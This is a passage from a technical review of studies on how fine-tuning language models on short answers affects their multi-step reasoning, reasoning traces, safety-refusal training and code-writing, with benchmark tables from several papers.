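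A 2026 revision of the paper adds experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, whose starting score is well above zero. After training on direct answers to law questions, the model fell from 79.9% to 28.2% on GSM8K. When the researchers explicitly asked for worked solutions, it scored even lower, at 12.9%. Its responses still averaged only 17 to 19 tokens, about one sentence. We therefore can't tell from this test how well it would have reasoned had it written more. The researchers found no answer-extraction errors that explained the fall, but they did not establish its cause. This is still the clearest case here of a capable recent model that stopped writing steps after training on short answers and got far fewer multi-step problems right.

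The result was quite different when the same model was trained on mathematics first. Its accuracy was then 74.8% before the legal training and 71.2% after, averaged over five runs. Those runs used a learning rate chosen to protect mathematics, but even at twice that rate, accuracy stayed at about 67%. Perhaps the mathematics training linked written steps so firmly to this kind of question that legal prompts no longer interfered, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

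### Short answers and worked answers to the same questions

The best-controlled comparison comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 193,000 questions with short answers about charts, documents, diagrams and photographs, and used GPT-4o to write reasoning that led to each answer. The short answers were usually under 5 tokens, while the reasoning was typically about 100. The researchers trained copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-NeXT, on the short answers, on the reasoning, or on both. Every copy was also trained on 450 examples meant to preserve its ability to give either a short answer or reasoning when asked, and a baseline copy was trained on little else.

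They then tested each copy twice, once asking for a short answer and once asking for reasoning first. ChartQA asks about charts, and MathVista is a set of mathematical problems with pictures:

| Training responses | Asked for | ChartQA | MathVista | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Short answer | 70.2 | 39.3 | 65.5 |
| Baseline | Reasoning | 71.2 | 40.3 | 62.7 |
| Short answers | Short answer | 73.7 | 43.2 | 71.1 |
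| Short answers | Reasoning | 71.8 | 38.6 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning | Short answer | 71.8 | 41.9 | 69.7 |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 82.2 | 49.2 | 73.2 |
| Both | Short answer | 76.1 | 44.3 | 72.8 |
| Both | Reasoning | 83.0 | 50.6 | 74.4 |

In this study, training on short answers did not damage reasoning overall. The average score with reasoning rose from 62.7 to 65.6, and the only sizeable fall among the calculation tests was on MathVista, from 40.3 to 38.6. But it did not teach the model to reason better about charts, the task it was trained on. The ChartQA score with reasoning changed by 0.6 points, compared with 11 points after training on written reasoning.

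The 450 extra examples may explain the difference. They are a tiny share of the data, but they trained the model to respond differently when asked for reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B's legal training included no such examples. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including model, subject and the number of trainable weights. The reasoning data also has a slight advantage on MathVista because it included 16,000 additional geometry questions.

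Multi-step accuracy can also fall when the training data includes written steps. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on 39,000 examples from each of six mathematics datasets made up of worked solutions, some with code. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model scored 46.20% before fine-tuning and between 23.94% and 40.78% afterward, depending on the dataset. On the easier GSM8K problems, three of the datasets raised its score and three lowered it. Xu and colleagues think catastrophic forgetting is the likely cause. Since a model can lose nearly half its score on a mathematics benchmark after training on worked mathematics solutions, a fall after training on short answers does not by itself show that the short answers caused it.

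Several studies, over several generations of models, have found that training on answers alone is a poor way to teach models multi-step problems. The evidence that it also harms performance on other tasks is weaker. Results vary with the model, the learning rate and the other training data, and most of these studies did not vary the form of the responses while holding the rest constant.

### Tasks that gain little from steps

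For many questions, a model loses nothing by answering at once. Even the copy of LLaVA-NeXT trained on both kinds of response did better without reasoning on three of the eight tests:

| Test | What it asks about | Short answer | Reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Charts | 76.1 | 83.0 | +6.9 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | 44.3 | 50.6 | +6.3 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 90.4 | 92.7 | +2.3 |
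| InfoVQA | Infographics | 50.6 | 51.6 | +1.0 |
| A-OKVQA | General knowledge about photographs | 85.4 | 86.2 | +0.8 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 79.4 | 78.5 | −0.9 |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 82.9 | 81.8 | −1.1 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 73.1 | 71.1 | −2.0 |

The large gains are on the two tests that involve calculation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many questions in the bottom three tests require the model to find and copy a fact, and that a long explanation doesn't help with this and may do harm. They did not test this idea further, but it fits the theory, since a layer can do the work of finding one item in a document in parallel.

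Steps can also fail to help because the model lacks the facts. A small model can learn to set out an argument about history without knowing the dates it needs. Magister and colleagues trained T5 XXL on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions combine several pieces of general knowledge. Training on the reasoning included in the dataset raised accuracy from 68.12%, the answer-only score, to 71.98%, a much smaller gain than on arithmetic. With reasoning written by PaLM or GPT-3, accuracy fell slightly below the answer-only score, though these training sets were also a fifth smaller.

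Lobo and colleagues also found that removing the later reasoning steps of Llama and GPT-3.5 changed the final answer more often on GSM8K math problems than on medical and common-sense questions. On a multiple-choice question about a patient's symptoms, the model's answer is often fixed before the reasoning is complete, whereas the last step of an arithmetic problem requires a number that the model doesn't have until it has written the previous step.

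Training on written reasoning can even improve a model's short answers. The copy of LLaVA-NeXT trained only on reasoning gave better short answers than the copy trained only on short answers on all three tests of reading documents, infographics and text in photographs. It scored 3.2 points higher on DocVQA and 0.3 and 0.2 points higher on the other two. An organisation that wants quick lookups may therefore still benefit from training on worked examples and asking for short answers when it uses the model.

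## What happens to models that were trained to reason before answering?

Fine-tuning can stop a reasoning model from writing its reasoning trace, even when the training responses include explanations. Twist and colleagues call this effect reasoning-trace collapse. As fine-tuning goes on, the model produces fewer complete, non-empty traces, whether or not its answers get worse.

Researchers fine-tuned four open models on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training responses explained before answering and lacked only the marked-off reasoning trace. Fine-tuning on them eliminated the traces two models produced on chemistry questions, and those of a third model in one of two training formats.

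### Two ways to leave out a trace

Training software has to fit each example into the model's chat template, the layout that separates the user's text from the model's response. If the data contains no reasoning trace, the software can either insert an empty reasoning block, with the closing marker directly after the opening one, or omit the block and start with the answer. Both formats teach the model to skip its reasoning, but at different tokens.

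If the training examples start with an empty reasoning block, the first target token is the block's opening marker. A reasoning model already gives this token a high probability, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. The model would normally continue with a word such as "Okay", but the example closes the block. Each example therefore makes the model more likely to close the block immediately and less likely to start reasoning. If the examples have no block, the first target token is the opening word of the explanation, so each example lowers the probability of the opening marker itself.

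The results fit this account closely. All of Qwen3-8B's chemistry responses had an empty trace after training with empty blocks, and none had a trace at all after training without blocks. NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B behaved the same way.

### Four models compared

The other two models were Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo-3-7B. Twist and colleagues trained all four with LoRA for three passes through the data and repeated each run with a second random seed. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and EvalPlus. These are the results at the end of training, with "traces" standing for the valid reasoning rate:

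| Model | Training format | Chemistry traces | GSM8K traces | EvalPlus traces | Chemistry accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 73.0% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 28.9% | 95.3% |
| | Empty block | 0% | 60.2% | 92.0% | 54.1% | 79.5% |
| | No block | 0% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 52.3% | 96.3% |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 73.0% | 100% | 89.8% | 34.0% | 94.5% |
| | Empty block | 0% | 99.8% | 87.7% | 51.4% | 93.0% |
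| | No block | 0% | 99.4% | 88.5% | 53.5% | 92.4% |
| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 57.4% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 32.4% | 85.9% |
| | Empty block | 70.9% | 100% | 93.2% | 43.2% | 70.1% |
| | No block | 0.2% | 58.6% | 68.6% | 54.5% | 69.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 83.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| | Empty block | 61.5% | 79.7% | 88.3% | 22.9% | 74.8% |
| | No block | 59.2% | 44.9% | 97.3% | 19.9% | 41.4% |

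Many of these figures are uncertain by about seven points either way, so small differences mean little, but the collapses are far larger and happen quickly. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate on chemistry fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700 under both seeds. Each step used four examples, so most of the reasoning traces had disappeared before the model had seen every training question once.

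Chemistry accuracy rose in the models that lost their traces, but not all of the gain reflects better chemistry. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 28.9% on chemistry. It never completed a trace in 27% of its responses, which scored zero, and it was right in 39.6% of the responses with a valid trace. If it had finished every response and been right equally often, it would have scored about 40%, so up to 11 points of its 25-point gain could come from finishing more responses. The true figure is probably lower, since a model is more likely to run on without finishing when a question is hard.

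Neither format is safe for every model. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B kept far more reasoning traces when trained without blocks, while Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B kept far more when trained with empty ones. For all three models, the more harmful format on this benchmark was the default in the model's own template. Qwen3-8B may be sensitive to empty blocks because it already has a mode for answering without reasoning. *Qwen3 Best Practices*, part of the documentation for the ms-swift training toolkit, shows that software turns this mode on by starting the response with an empty block. Training on empty blocks may therefore teach the model to enter the mode by itself. Twist and colleagues did not test this explanation.

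A model can keep writing valid traces and still lose accuracy. With empty blocks, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, remained about 98% accurate on GSM8K whenever it wrote a valid trace.

Olmo-3-7B fails in another way, partly because its template inserts the opening marker, so every response starts inside the reasoning trace. The model can still skip its reasoning by closing the trace immediately, as it did in 9.4% of its EvalPlus responses after training on empty blocks. But on chemistry and GSM8K, nearly all of its invalid traces were never closed. On chemistry, nearly all of these unclosed traces ran to the limit of about 32,000 tokens, while on GSM8K the model almost always ended its response before the limit, still inside the trace. In one run without blocks, 55.1% of the GSM8K responses had an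 unclosed trace, but only 0.4% reached the limit.

One possible reason is that Olmo-3-7B learned to write an explanation, give the answer and stop, as in the training responses. With the opening marker already in place, all of this text would count as an unfinished trace, so there would be no separate answer to score even if the text contained the right one. Twist and colleagues suggest a different cause, an interaction with the model's earlier reinforcement learning, but they did not establish it. They also point out that the unfinished reasoning need not be wrong. The fall in GSM8K accuracy from 96.5% to 41.4% may therefore overstate how much mathematical ability the model lost.

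### Which prompts lose their traces

Code was less affected than mathematics in most of these runs, but this seems to depend on the subject of the training data. Twist and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately on 2,674 mathematics problems and the same number of programming tasks. With empty reasoning blocks, training on mathematics removed the reasoning traces on GSM8K and chemistry, while many more remained on EvalPlus. After training on programming, the clearest collapse was on EvalPlus.

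The traces therefore tend to disappear on prompts that resemble the training prompts, much as shared labels around the question increased interference in Ren and colleagues' experiments. The chemistry and GSM8K test prompts also share an instruction to put the final answer in a box, which may help the damage spread between those two subjects. The code prompts lack this instruction.

The larger Qwen3-14B also quickly lost its reasoning traces on chemistry questions in both formats, while its chemistry accuracy improved. These extra experiments used only one seed each, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact figure.

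### Keeping the traces

The simplest remedy is to keep the empty block in the training text but leave it out of the loss. The block is then still part of the model's context, but the model isn't trained to produce it. Twist and colleagues tested two versions of this loss masking. One masks only the empty block, and the other also masks the prompt, so that only the response counts towards the loss.

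ms-swift recommends leaving out the empty block, and its documentation offers two further options. Trainers can add a tag to each question that tells Qwen3 not to reason, which gives the model a reason for the empty block. They can also mix in responses, with traces, that a reasoning model has generated for other questions. The documentation gives no test results for any of these methods, which is part of the reason Twist and colleagues ran theirs.

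They compared masking with adding reasoning traces from a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The teacher received each question and its answer, and wrote a short summary of the reasoning. This produced traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples, and the other 266 stayed in the data without one.

| Model | Remedy | Chemistry traces | GSM8K traces | Chemistry accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
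| Qwen3-8B | Mask the block | 81.4% | 99.8% | 42.8% | 96.5% |
| | Response only | 83.0% | 99.6% | 45.1% | 96.5% |
| | Teacher traces | 99.2% | 99.6% | 50.8% | 96.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | Mask the block | 75.4% | 100% | 44.3% | 94.7% |
| | Response only | 82.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| | Teacher traces | 97.9% | 100% | 44.7% | 92.8% |
| Llama-R1-8B | Mask the block | 61.7% | 100% | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| | Response only | 53.7% | 99.0% | 38.9% | 77.5% |
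| | Teacher traces | 98.2% | 100% | 55.3% | 68.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Mask the block | 61.9% | 69.3% | 20.7% | 64.8% |
| | Response only | 71.3% | 52.5% | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| | Teacher traces | 23.6% | 21.9% | 10.9% | 21.1% |

For Qwen3-8B, masking prevented the damage on GSM8K but reduced the gain in chemistry. The model scored 42.8% on chemistry with the block masked, compared with 54.1% after ordinary training. Most of that gap comes from traces it never finished. When it completed a trace, it was right 52.5% of the time, close to its accuracy without traces. Masking also worked for Qwen3-14B, and for Qwen3-8B in most tests after mathematics and programming training.

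Training with teacher traces shows that Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B stop writing reasoning traces because the fine-tuning data lacks them, not because it covers chemistry. With the same questions and answers, the three models lost almost all of their chemistry traces when fine-tuned in their default formats on data without reasoning. When nearly all of the training examples included a teacher trace, they wrote valid traces in about 98% to 99% of chemistry responses.

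Olmo-3-7B is the exception. After training on teacher traces, it produced valid reasoning on only 21.9% of GSM8K questions, worse than after training with no traces. In one run, 78.9% of its GSM8K responses ended inside the trace and none reached the length limit. The teacher's examples all had a closing marker, so the model can't simply have copied unclosed traces from them. The result also depends on when the model is tested, since it still had valid traces on 63.3% of GSM8K questions at the checkpoint with the best chemistry accuracy.

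The way the teacher wrote its traces may also have been a weakness. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the generator, the problems and the check for correct answers the same, and varied only whether the generator saw the answer along with a request to reach it. Training a strong reasoning model on its own answer-led reasoning sharply lowered its accuracy. The harm came more from the request to reason towards the answer than from seeing it. Twist and colleagues used a similar prompt, which asked the teacher to explain how to arrive at a given answer. But Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B did about as well on GSM8K after training on the teacher's traces as before, so any such harm was small for them.

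### Training on a single word or symbol

Other experiments in 2026 used actual direct answers as responses. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given moment in a group conversation. Each training response was a single token meaning either "speak" or "stay silent". They then tested the model with reasoning on and off. Their main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives both decisions equal weight, although few moments call for speaking.

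| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Off | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| | On | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| After training | Off | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| | On | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Training on direct answers made the model much better at answering directly and worse at answering after reasoning. The last two columns show that, with reasoning on, it mainly became too ready to speak, missing fewer of the right moments than before but raising far more false alarms. The model may now need less evidence before it speaks, rather than having lost reasoning skill. The test is also small, since its percentages imply that only 38 of the 400 moments called for speaking.

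After the same kind of training, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, improved from 0.494 to 0.562 with reasoning on. It scored 0.713 with reasoning off. Mendi and Bent count this as the same pattern because reasoning lowered the trained model's score, but the training seems to have helped in both modes and helped direct answers more.

Mendi and Bent also tried a form of masking different from Twist and colleagues'. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own traces, keeping only those that led to a correct decision, and applied the loss only to the decision. The model still wrote traces about 99% of the time, but its score with reasoning on fell from 0.536 to 0.455 even when speaking was as rare in the training data as in the test, and to 0.357 when half the training examples called for speaking. The researchers think the method can't teach the model much because it already got every training example right.

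Li and colleagues saw a more complete failure in their steel-frame experiments. After they trained Qwen3-8B to give storey rankings directly, they asked it to reason first, and every response hit the token limit without closing its reasoning trace. Further training on 4,000 short explanations, about 170 tokens each, fixed this completely. But with reasoning off, the repaired model identified the right storey in 67.3% of cases, down from 74.7%, and switching reasoning on brought no clear improvement.

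The failure to close any reasoning trace would be easier to interpret if we knew how the original Qwen3-8B behaved under the same token limit. Li and colleagues allowed at most 768 tokens when they later trained the model with reasoning on. If they used a similar limit here, the original model might often have hit it too, since reasoning models can write thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

### A tutoring test with empty traces

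Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, trained Qwen3-14B to judge tutors' replies to students who had made a mistake in mathematics. The model had to answer "Yes", "No" or "To some extent" to questions such as whether the tutor had identified the mistake. They trained it with LoRA and then compared its macro-F1 with reasoning on and off:

| What the model judged | No fine-tuning, reasoning off | No fine-tuning, reasoning on | Fine-tuned, reasoning off | Fine-tuned, reasoning on |
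|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the tutor identified the mistake | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Whether the tutor located it | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Whether the tutor gave useful guidance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Whether the student had a clear next step | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

When the researchers read the failed responses, they found empty reasoning traces followed by solutions to the student's mathematics problem instead of the verdict they had asked for. In the original shared dataset, "Yes" is the right label for nearly 78% of replies on the first question, so a program that always printed "Yes" would score about 0.29. The model scored 0.22, as we would expect if its responses often contained no usable label, so the score doesn't show that it had become worse at judging tutors.

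The paper is inconsistent about the model's output limit. Its description of the method gives a limit of 64 new tokens, but its discussion of these results gives 1,024 tokens for reasoning on each question. With only 64, few traces would have finished. But a short limit can't easily explain why the traces were empty, and the model without fine-tuning gave an unusable response only 1% to 2% of the time with reasoning on.

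Adding 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data brought the first score back to 0.72, with no unusable responses. These examples were also tutor replies with short labels, which suggests that short labels alone did not cause the failure. The new examples mostly made the rarer labels more common, and they may also have taught the model more firmly to write a label. The recovered score doesn't show that the model was reasoning again, since it could have reached 0.72 by giving the label immediately, as it did with reasoning off.

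### Training models to refuse

Developers also train reasoning models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can be short. Leaving reasoning out of the refusals alone can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3 models on their own responses to harmless and harmful requests, either with full reasoning traces throughout or with the traces removed from the refusals only. Qwen3-4B's average pass@1 on reasoning tests was 77.2% with all the traces and 57.8% without those in the refusals. It also gave more harmful responses when trained without them.

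Earlier work found a similar loss in a larger model. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, lost 30.91% of its average reasoning accuracy after training on direct refusals, but only 7.09% after training on SafeChain, a safety dataset generated by a reasoning model. The two datasets differ in more than their reasoning, so this comparison is weaker than the one in *ThinkSafe*. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training on direct refusals reduced the accuracy of the 7B version of s1.1 from 57.8% to 18.5%. Its accuracy fell only to 48.7% when the researchers first refined the refusal data to suit the model better.

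*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that training on refusals with LoRA, instead of changing all the weights, avoids this damage. Twist and colleagues used LoRA throughout and still found damage in chemistry, but in their tests, reasoning traces tended to survive on prompts unlike the training ones. Harmful requests are likewise very different from mathematics problems. LoRA may therefore limit how far the damage spreads without protecting prompts like those used in training.

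### What a surviving trace is worth

A trace that counts as valid may still be wrong or have no effect on the answer. To check for errors, Twist and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces from before the chemistry training and 100 from after it. It graded 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones as correct. Valid traces were therefore correct about as often after the training as before, at least for this one model on fairly easy problems.

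It is harder to test whether the model uses its trace. When Mendi and Bent cut the original Qwen3-8B's reasoning short, many of its decisions about speaking changed, and even more changed when they replaced the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format rather than losing the content. The disturbance pushed the model towards nearly always speaking, as it does when it doesn't reason. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back towards the originals, so the content had a modest influence.

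They also trained simple classifiers to predict the decision from the model's internal activity. Before the trace began, these did little better than classifiers that saw only the text of the conversation. By the end of the trace, they could predict the decision almost perfectly. In the model trained on single tokens, with reasoning off, they could do so as soon as the model had read the prompt. The original model seems to reach its decision while it writes the trace, which is some evidence that the trace is more than an explanation added afterwards. But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, and at the end of a trace it may just be detecting the conclusion the model has already written.

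## What happens to general code-writing ability?

Researchers have tested how training on direct answers affects reasoning far more often than how it affects programming. Most studies that report coding scores before and after fine-tuning used other training data, such as source code or mathematics. In the closest match, a study from October 2026, two models failed most or all of their coding tests after learning to sort short texts into categories.

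### Training on labels and short answers

In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to repair models damaged by fine-tuning. To produce such models, they used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on narrow datasets, then tested each copy on 15 general benchmarks. Three of the datasets call for very short responses. In LEDGAR, the model sorts contract clauses into ten types; in SNIPS, it sorts requests to a voice assistant into seven; and in DROP, it answers questions about a passage, with answers such as a number or a name.

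| Model | Training data | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of 12 answer-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 56.1 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| | LEDGAR (labels) | 22.0 | 28.8 | 61.3 |
| | SNIPS (labels) | 1.8 | 0.0 | 57.6 |
| | DROP (short answers) | 51.8 | 58.8 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 36.6 | 47.6 | 62.7 |
| | LEDGAR (labels) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| | SNIPS (labels) | 12.2 | 1.2 | 52.9 |
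| | DROP (short answers) | 13.4 | 25.4 | 59.9 |

On the multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to write anything, scores fell by about ten points at most, while some coding scores fell to zero. Testing these models only with multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the damage.

The zeros look more like a change in what the models write than a complete loss of programming skill. A model that had only become worse at programming should still solve a few of the easiest problems, but Llama solved none on either benchmark after training on LEDGAR. Llama's score on the MATH benchmark also fell from 19.9% to zero with all three datasets. A change in output may not explain everything, though, since Llama also scored lower on tests where it didn't have to write.

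If the gradient argument is right, HumanEval scores could understate this kind of damage, because the prompts already contain the function's opening line. The only clear case was Llama trained on SNIPS, which kept a third of its HumanEval score and almost none of its MBPP score. Llama trained on DROP and Qwen trained on LEDGAR kept a larger share of their MBPP scores than of their HumanEval scores. One possible reason is that training on labels also teaches a model to stop after a few tokens, which would ruin a function even if the prompt had begun it.

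DROP did much less harm to Qwen than either set of labels. DROP's answers vary from question to question, whereas SNIPS has only seven possible responses, so a model can lower its loss on SNIPS by narrowing its output to those seven. The datasets differ in many other ways, though, and Tang and colleagues did not train a copy on the same questions with worked answers. They also started from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A company would more often start from an instruction-tuned model, which might be harmed more or less.

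In one printed example, Qwen had been fine-tuned on MASSIVE, another set of requests to a voice assistant, and had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. It still wrote out a calculation, but the reasoning was wrong. The calculation accounted for the repeated E but didn't account for the repeated L, so the answer was 2,520 instead of 1,260.

### The size of the weight changes

A large drop in coding scores may be due more to the learning rate than to the length of the responses. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one of two narrow datasets, iGSM (synthetic school mathematics) or MedCalc (medical calculations). With an ordinary learning rate, the model's average score on six general tests, four of them on coding, fell by more than half. With a tenth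 of that rate, the average fell only from 57.1% to 49.6% after training on iGSM.

The model still learned its new task at the lower learning rate, with its accuracy on iGSM rising from 18.4% to 93.0%. The researchers did not compare short responses with long ones, so their results don't show whether short answers are worse. But the results do make a collapse in coding scores weak evidence against short answers, unless the short-answer and long-answer training used the same learning rate.

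At the other extreme, *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports almost no loss. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a language for long algebraic calculations in physics. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the original weights, and trained only 0.5% as many parameters as the model contains. The model's HumanEval score fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one problem. The training responses were programs, so fine-tuning never taught the model to answer without code. Tang and colleagues also used LoRA, so training few parameters is not enough protection by itself.

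### A company's own code

Code-writing can also suffer when the training data consists entirely of code. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, trained six code models on 120,000 C++ files from the Tencent department that runs WeChat. The models learned to predict every token of the files. Given 20 lines of the company's code, they then had to write the next one, and the share of exact matches rose from 24.8% to 44.2% on average. On public benchmarks, the same models did worse:

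| Test | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 44.72 | 33.95 | −10.8 | −24.1% |
| MBPP | 62.41 | 55.14 | −7.3 | −11.7% |
| CRUXEval, predicting the output | 36.64 | 34.25 | −2.4 | −6.5% |
| CRUXEval, predicting an input | 28.71 | 27.15 | −1.6 | −5.4% |
| Translating C# to Java | 45.72 | 45.02 | −0.7 | −1.5% |
| Translating Java to C# | 35.09 | 35.60 | +0.5 | +1.5% |

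The researchers describe these results as falls of 24.1% on HumanEval, 11.7% on MBPP, and 6.5% and 5.8% on the two CRUXEval tasks. These are relative falls, and the researchers' own averages give 5.4% for the last one, not 5.8%. For translation, they switch to absolute changes without saying so, and report a fall of 0.7 and a rise of 0.5 on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

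The MBPP figure is unreliable. The fine-tuned 7B Qwen model has exactly the same MBPP scores as the fine-tuned 0.5B one, 36.09% on the original tests and 29.82% on the stricter ones, so one pair is probably a copying error. The six printed scores also average 52.7%, not 55.1%. Without those two models, MBPP scores fell by only 2.3 points on average.

HumanEval results varied widely too. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B fell from 46.3% to 22.0%, while DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved three fewer problems. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved slightly on both CRUXEval tasks.

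Here, fine-tuning narrowed the models to continuing long C++ files. This training still involved writing code and included no direct answers, but HumanEval requires a different form of output, a Python function that matches an English description. CRUXEval requires only a short value to complete a line, which may be why performance on it fell less, but the scores don't show whether the failed programs had the wrong form or the wrong logic.

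Instruction tuning can make a model worse at one kind of coding task and better at another. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared base code models with their instruction-tuned versions on infilling, where the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes only the missing part, and on guided completion, where it continues a function from a description in the comments. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 54.9% on an infilling version of HumanEval, against 73.3% for the base model. On BigCodeBench, which tests guided completion, it scored 57.5%, against 51.8% for the base model.

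The same contrast appears within a single set of Python classes. Instruction tuning lowered the 14B model's score from 82.5% to 78.8% on filling in one missing line, but raised it from 36.1% to 63.6% on writing a whole missing method from a description. Chang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tend to add unrequested code, which is often harmless at the end of a file but can break the code that follows when inserted in a gap. The smallest Qwen model was an exception, improving at HumanEval infilling after instruction tuning.

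### Writing a program and predicting what it does

"Coding" can refer to three abilities, and fine-tuning can change each without changing the others. In the airline example, asking a model for a program that computes the rise in operating expenses tests whether it can write code. Giving it the finished code and asking what the program prints tests whether it can follow code. Giving it only the table, the question and an interpreter tests whether it will write a program when one would help, without being told to.

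Of the three, only following code is naturally suited to training on direct answers. In 2024, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on almost 140,000 Python functions, each with a line that gave its result, such as `assert f("ab") == "ba"`. The model learned to fill in the value after `==` without writing any steps. Its accuracy on new functions rose significantly, then levelled off while its accuracy on the training examples kept rising.

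To estimate the highest score this training could produce, the researchers also made the task easier than a fair test by training the model on the benchmark's own functions with different inputs. The model then roughly matched GPT-4's scores without a chain of thought, with 67% for predicting an input and 63% for predicting an output, but it never reached 70% on either task. The untuned Code Llama had scored 46.5% and 41.1%. Direct answers can therefore teach a model a good deal about short programs that avoid hard arithmetic.

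The order of inputs and outputs in the training examples affected how well the model predicted inputs. The matching format puts the output first, as in `assert "ba" == f("ab")`, so the output comes before the input that the model predicts. A copy trained on the opposite order scored almost 10% lower, though still above the untuned model. Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had not fully learned that the two formats mean the same thing. But a model trained with the input first also learns to predict outputs from inputs, not inputs from outputs. The gap may therefore reflect a different skill as well as a different format.

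CRUXEval did not test whether the fine-tuned model could still write programs, and it listed the effect of such training on code-writing as an open question. A model can be good at writing code but poor at predicting what code does. Phi-1, a small model trained on textbook-style code, beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but correctly predicted only 23.3% of outputs and 13.9% of inputs, among the lowest scores of the 20 models tested.

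### Why skipping the explanation may do less harm

A program contains the intermediate steps that a bare number leaves out. In the airline program, the first two lines calculate each year's expenses, and the third subtracts one from the other. Training on bare code therefore lets the model work in stages, unlike training on bare numbers.

An experiment on the order of code and explanation supports this view. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning and the program separate in their training data so that either could come first. Models trained to write the program first and explain it afterwards scored 9.86% higher, in relative terms, than models trained to reason first. A gain of that size would raise a score of 50% to about 55%.

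An explanation that follows the code can't help the model write that code. The advantage of writing the code first must come from what the model learned during training, or from avoiding some harm that the reasoning does when it comes first. For example, a model that starts with a mistaken plan may then write a program that follows it. For numerical answers, reasoning first should work better. Despite this result, planning may still help with code, because a model may need to compare several algorithms before it starts writing a difficult program, and the ones it rejects won't appear in the program.

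Asking a model for steps can even lower its coding score. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, put a short comment such as "Think step by step" before each HumanEval problem and compared the results with those for the plain prompt:

| Model | Version | Plain prompt | Prompt for steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
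| | Instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Base | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Base | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |

At 1.5B parameters, instruction tuning reversed the effect of the prompt. The larger models showed no such reversal, and their small changes after instruction tuning could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B showed no significant effect in either version.

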